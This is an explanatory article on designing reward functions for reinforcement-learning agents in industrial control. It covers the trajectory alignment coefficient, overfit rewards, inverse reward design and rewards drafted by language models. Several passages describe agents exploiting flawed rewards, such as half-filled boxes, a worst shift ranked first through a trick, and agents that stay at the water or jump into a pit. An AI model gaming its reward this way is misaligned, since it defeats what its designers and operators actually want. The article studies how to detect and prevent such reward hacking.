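Plant staff may not be able to put a number on a shift, but they can often say which of two shifts was better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such judgements into a score for the reward, the *trajectory alignment coefficient*. A trajectory is the record of one run. People rank pairs of runs, the reward and its discount factor rank the same pairs by return, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

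$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and $Q$ is the number in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the people's ranking. The result ranges from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings).

Suppose the packing supervisors rank the normal shift first, then full speed, then the stopped line, and half-filled boxes last because someone has to reopen them all. The four shifts make six pairs. The original reward orders three pairs correctly but ranks half-filled boxes too high in the other three, so the coefficient is 0. The reward for full boxes only gives a coefficient of 1.

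The coefficient can be high even when the reward function has a serious fault. If engineers rank 20 shifts and the reward function gives the same order, except that it puts the worst shift first because the agent used a trick, 171 of the 190 pairs agree and 19 don't. The coefficient is then 0.8, but an agent that finds the trick has an incentive to use it. It is therefore worth also checking which shift scores highest.

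The runs should also differ widely, because similar runs cover little of what the agent might do. Muslimani and colleagues generated theirs with agents partly trained on different rewards. In their small test problem, coefficients from 12 runs correlated strongly with those from 1,200. They also proved that potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged in tasks without a fixed end if the runs in each pair start under the same conditions. Otherwise, shaping could raise or lower a shift's score because it began with a full rack.

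The researchers tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose between two finished reward formulas. The practitioners picked the formula that trained better agents in 65% of their choices when they saw only the formulas and an expert's ranking of 12 runs, and in 93% when they also saw the coefficients. Seeing the coefficients also lowered their average workload rating from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. However, the "expert" ranking came from the task's true score, so it contained no human errors or disagreements. The researchers also left the work of producing a ranking out of the time savings they measured.

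*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, used real human judgements and a harder task. Eleven practitioners each set eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. For 15 pairs of runs, they all saw which run an expert preferred and the return their own weights gave each run. Six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the target pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five.

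The groups were very small, and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. One complete success and four complete failures would produce the figures for the group of five. Setting the weights also remained laborious, and participants made an average of 44 adjustments each with the coefficient and 50 without it.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose choosing the comparisons so that each answer narrows down the weights as much as possible. On the packing line, a supervisor might compare a shift with 400 boxes and 10 jams to one with 430 boxes and 14 jams. If the supervisor prefers the first shift, avoiding four jams is worth more than 30 boxes, so the penalty per jam should be more than 7.5 points and the engineers' figure of 5 is too low. If the supervisor would accept the extra four jams for 60 more boxes, the penalty should be less than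 15 points. The next question can test a value halfway between these limits.

The method assumes that the answers are consistent and that the reward is a weighted sum of the right terms. If the only terms are boxes and jams, no choice of weights can account for half the boxes being half empty. Shi and Knox recommend replacing a measure that an agent could exploit with several, chosen so that the agent can't satisfy them all without roughly achieving the goal. For the packing line, these could be the number of boxes and the weight of the finished pallets.

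### Record plant measures during training

Once training starts, engineers should log boxes, jams, energy, wear and rejected products separately from the reward. In a simulation of the Darmstadt heating network, total reward rose while the measure of uninterrupted running fell by more than two-thirds. Engineers would have missed that fall if they had plotted only the reward. Six of the 24 practitioners surveyed by Booth and colleagues had plotted the return while they were still changing the reward function. These plots are hard to interpret because changing the reward function can raise the return even if the agent behaves the same way.

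Averages can also hide rare, severe failures. Suppose one agent causes 10 jams in every shift, while another causes none in 19 shifts and 200 in the twentieth. Both average 10 jams per shift, and with equal output they earn the same average reward, but only the second has a shift that could stop the factory. The log should therefore include the worst shifts and how much results vary from shift to shift. It should also show results for each product and machine, because a good total can hide one badly served zone, as it did in the Moroccan building.

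Training the agent several times from different random seeds shows whether a good result was luck. If one training run in five fails, five runs have a 67% chance of including at least one failure, and ten runs have an 89% chance. In the spacecraft study, the researchers trained five agents on each reward. They saved five versions of each agent near the end of training and tested each version in five episodes, for a total of 125 test episodes per reward.

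Engineers can extend the comparison to the real plant by alternating the agent with the existing controller, as in the cooling trials.

### Tell a wrong reward from an uninformative one

These records help engineers apply the distinction from the background section.

| What the engineers see | Points to a wrong reward | Points to an uninformative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's return compared with the old controller's, under the same formula | Agent scores higher, but operators prefer the old controller | Agent scores lower |
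| Return and plant measures during training | Return rises while plant measures get worse | Both stay flat |
| Longer training or a larger network | Unwanted behaviour becomes more extreme | Behaviour improves |
| Training that starts from a known good policy | Agent moves away from it and earns more | Agent keeps or improves it |
| Rewards within an episode | They vary, and the unwanted behaviour earns them | They are almost the same whatever the agent does |
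| Several random seeds | Most agents settle on the same trick | Some agents succeed and others fail |

The last row is the weakest evidence, because all ten of Jueng's agents jumped into the pit at a reward of +5 even though the best policy was still to walk to the goal. Training from a good policy gives stronger evidence, but only if the return rises as the agent moves away from that policy. If the return falls, the cause may just be an unstable learning algorithm.

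A reward can also have both faults, in which case fixing one may expose the other.

In the survey, 13 of the 24 practitioners had changed the reward after seeing performance level off, and 11 had changed the algorithm or its settings (they could choose both answers). Changing the reward makes sense if the reward is at fault, but it carries a risk that Booth and colleagues later studied.

### How trial and error overfits a reward

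Booth and colleagues, some of them from Bosch, call a reward *overfit* if it beats an alternative with the algorithm and settings used to design it but does worse across a wider range of algorithms and settings. They tested for this in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should be hungry for as few of them as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty.

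A reward function in this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. The researchers tried nine values for each number and removed combinations that were obviously wrong, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each and ranked the reward functions by how many steps the agents spent without hunger throughout training. They then changed one setting and ranked the reward functions again. To compare algorithms, they used 107 reward functions that experts had written.

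| Change | Correlation between rankings ($\tau$) | Chance that two rewards keep their order |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 | 54% |
| Discount factor from 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO to A2C, a related algorithm | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO to DDQN, a form of Q-learning | −0.04 | 48% |

(The last column uses the conversion from the chip-placement section, which assumes no ties.)

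How two rewards ranked in one set-up barely predicted how they would rank in another. One reward gave +0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. In 1,000 repeated training runs, agents with a discount factor of 0.8 averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger, compared with about 13,000 at 0.99.

Overfitting is probably only part of the explanation. A new discount factor can change which policy is best, so some rewards may have come to favour the wrong policy rather than become harder to learn from. Averages of only ten agents are also noisy, which lowers the correlations. In the comparison of algorithms, the plain reward of 1 for each step without hunger was the best of the 107 rewards for both PPO and A2C.

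The researchers then gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, an hour to train the best agent they could. Participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and 97% added intermediate rewards, although every available algorithm could learn without them.

To check the submitted rewards, the researchers calculated the best policy for each one, so bad luck in training could not affect the results. 25 of the 30 rewards led to the intended behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had written a reward that was wrong in at least one layout.

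The usual cause was rating how good each state was and turning the ratings into rewards, which comes naturally to engineers. Most participants (83%) did this, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant gave +1 for being fed and not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, +0.3 for hungry but not thirsty and −1 for both hungry and thirsty. The best policy under these rewards was to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the order of the states looks reasonable. The agent collects 0.3 points at most steps there, while each trip between food and water risks several steps at −1. On the packing line, a small reward for every minute without a jam would similarly reward the agent for leaving the belt off.

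Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfit, which the researchers define as having discarded a reward that did clearly better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is loose, because one win among several comparisons is enough and "clearly better" can mean only four extra steps without hunger per 200-step episode. Some gaps were much larger. With DDQN, one participant's discarded reward gave 138,092 steps without hunger over training, and the submitted one gave 1,031.

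Booth and colleagues conclude that engineers should write two versions of the reward. The first states the goal and stays fixed, while the second helps train the agent and can be tuned like any other setting. Knox and colleagues would let designers change the first version too if an agent's behaviour changes their understanding of what they want.

Before accepting a tuned reward, engineers can retrain the agent with another algorithm, a different discount factor and a demand pattern or layout that they didn't use for tuning. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite a building-control study in which researchers rechecked their findings under different reward functions and weather. A tuned reward can overfit even when engineers vary one design choice at a time, as in the Munich study, if every trial uses the same algorithm and test orders.

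### Treat the written reward as evidence

Tests before and during training can't cover conditions that nobody foresaw. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues propose an agent that treats the written reward as evidence about the designer's goal, limited by the situations the designer had in mind.

Their method represents each reward as a list of weights on measurable features, such as boxes, jams and minutes with an overheated motor. If $w^*$ is the list of true weights and $\tilde w$ the written list, it assumes that

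$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\; w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big).$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ contains the average feature totals when an agent follows the written reward in the training environment, and $w^{*\top}\tilde\phi$ measures how good that behaviour is under the true weights. The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward that works well in training, and $\beta$ sets how reliable the designer is assumed to be. It then uses Bayes' rule to estimate which true weights are plausible, given the reward the designer wrote.

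Suppose the motor never overheats in the packing simulator, so the engineers leave overheating out of the reward. Any weight on overheating would have led to the same behaviour in training, so the written weight of zero is not evidence of what the engineers want. The agent might treat any weight from −5 to +5 points per hot minute as plausible. In the real plant, it can choose between a plan that earns 420 points with 30 hot minutes and one that earns 400 with none. If it takes the reward literally, it chooses the first plan. If it plans for the worst plausible weight, −5, it values the first plan at 420 − 150 = 270 points and chooses the second.

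The researchers tested inverse reward design in grid worlds where a robot crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. The training maps had no lava, but lava covered 5% of the test maps. Robots that took the reward literally often drove through it, while those using inverse reward design mostly avoided it. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about some squares, and the robot using inverse reward design went to a target that both sensors recognised. Both kinds of robot did worse when the reward depended on a classifier's labels for the terrain. For the literal robot, this was because the classifier could mistake lava for a target. For the other, it was because inferences about the reward were based on behaviour planned on already classified terrain, which made it harder to find reward weights that matched the behaviour and to estimate their uncertainty.

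This caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that would be good. On the packing line, it might reject a new carton that never jams. The method has to solve a planning problem repeatedly, which is slow in a large plant. It also works only if one of the candidate rewards is close to the true one.

It also assumes that the written reward works reasonably well in training, but five of the 30 participants in the grid-world study wrote rewards that failed even in the easier layouts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the estimated weights to be most useful for deciding what to ask the designer next. For example, an agent that asked the engineers whether overheating matters would avoid both burning out the motor and being needlessly cautious.

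### Test rewards drafted by language models

Researchers now use language models to write reward functions, including for production scheduling and building control. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), a review of language models in manufacturing, describes several such systems. Text2Reward (2023) generates reward code from a description of the task and its environment. Its rewards matched or beat those written by human experts in most of the robot manipulation tasks tested.

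LAMARL (2025) uses a language model to draft both a reward and a starting policy for teams of robots. It improved learning efficiency by an average of 185.9% and also worked on physical robots that arranged themselves into shapes. Because the language model supplied both the reward and the policy, the efficiency gain doesn't show how much the reward contributed.

A reward drafted by a language model can have the same gaps as one written by hand. *OccuReward* examines whether such rewards leave some groups of a building's occupants less comfortable than others. It measures the inequality with an index and feeds the result back to the model, which revises the reward. The index serves the same purpose as a separately logged plant measure, because an average comfort score could hide the inequality.

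Many of these tools judge a draft reward by training an agent on it, which the spacecraft researchers found too slow for their user study. A program that drafts, trains and revises also automates trial and error, and because it can try far more rewards than a person, it may overfit more to one algorithm and simulator. Engineers can reduce both problems by first scoring every draft on known behaviour. Scoring a hundred drafts for the packing line on the four shifts in the first table would take seconds, and the engineers could discard any that ranked the half-filled boxes highest.
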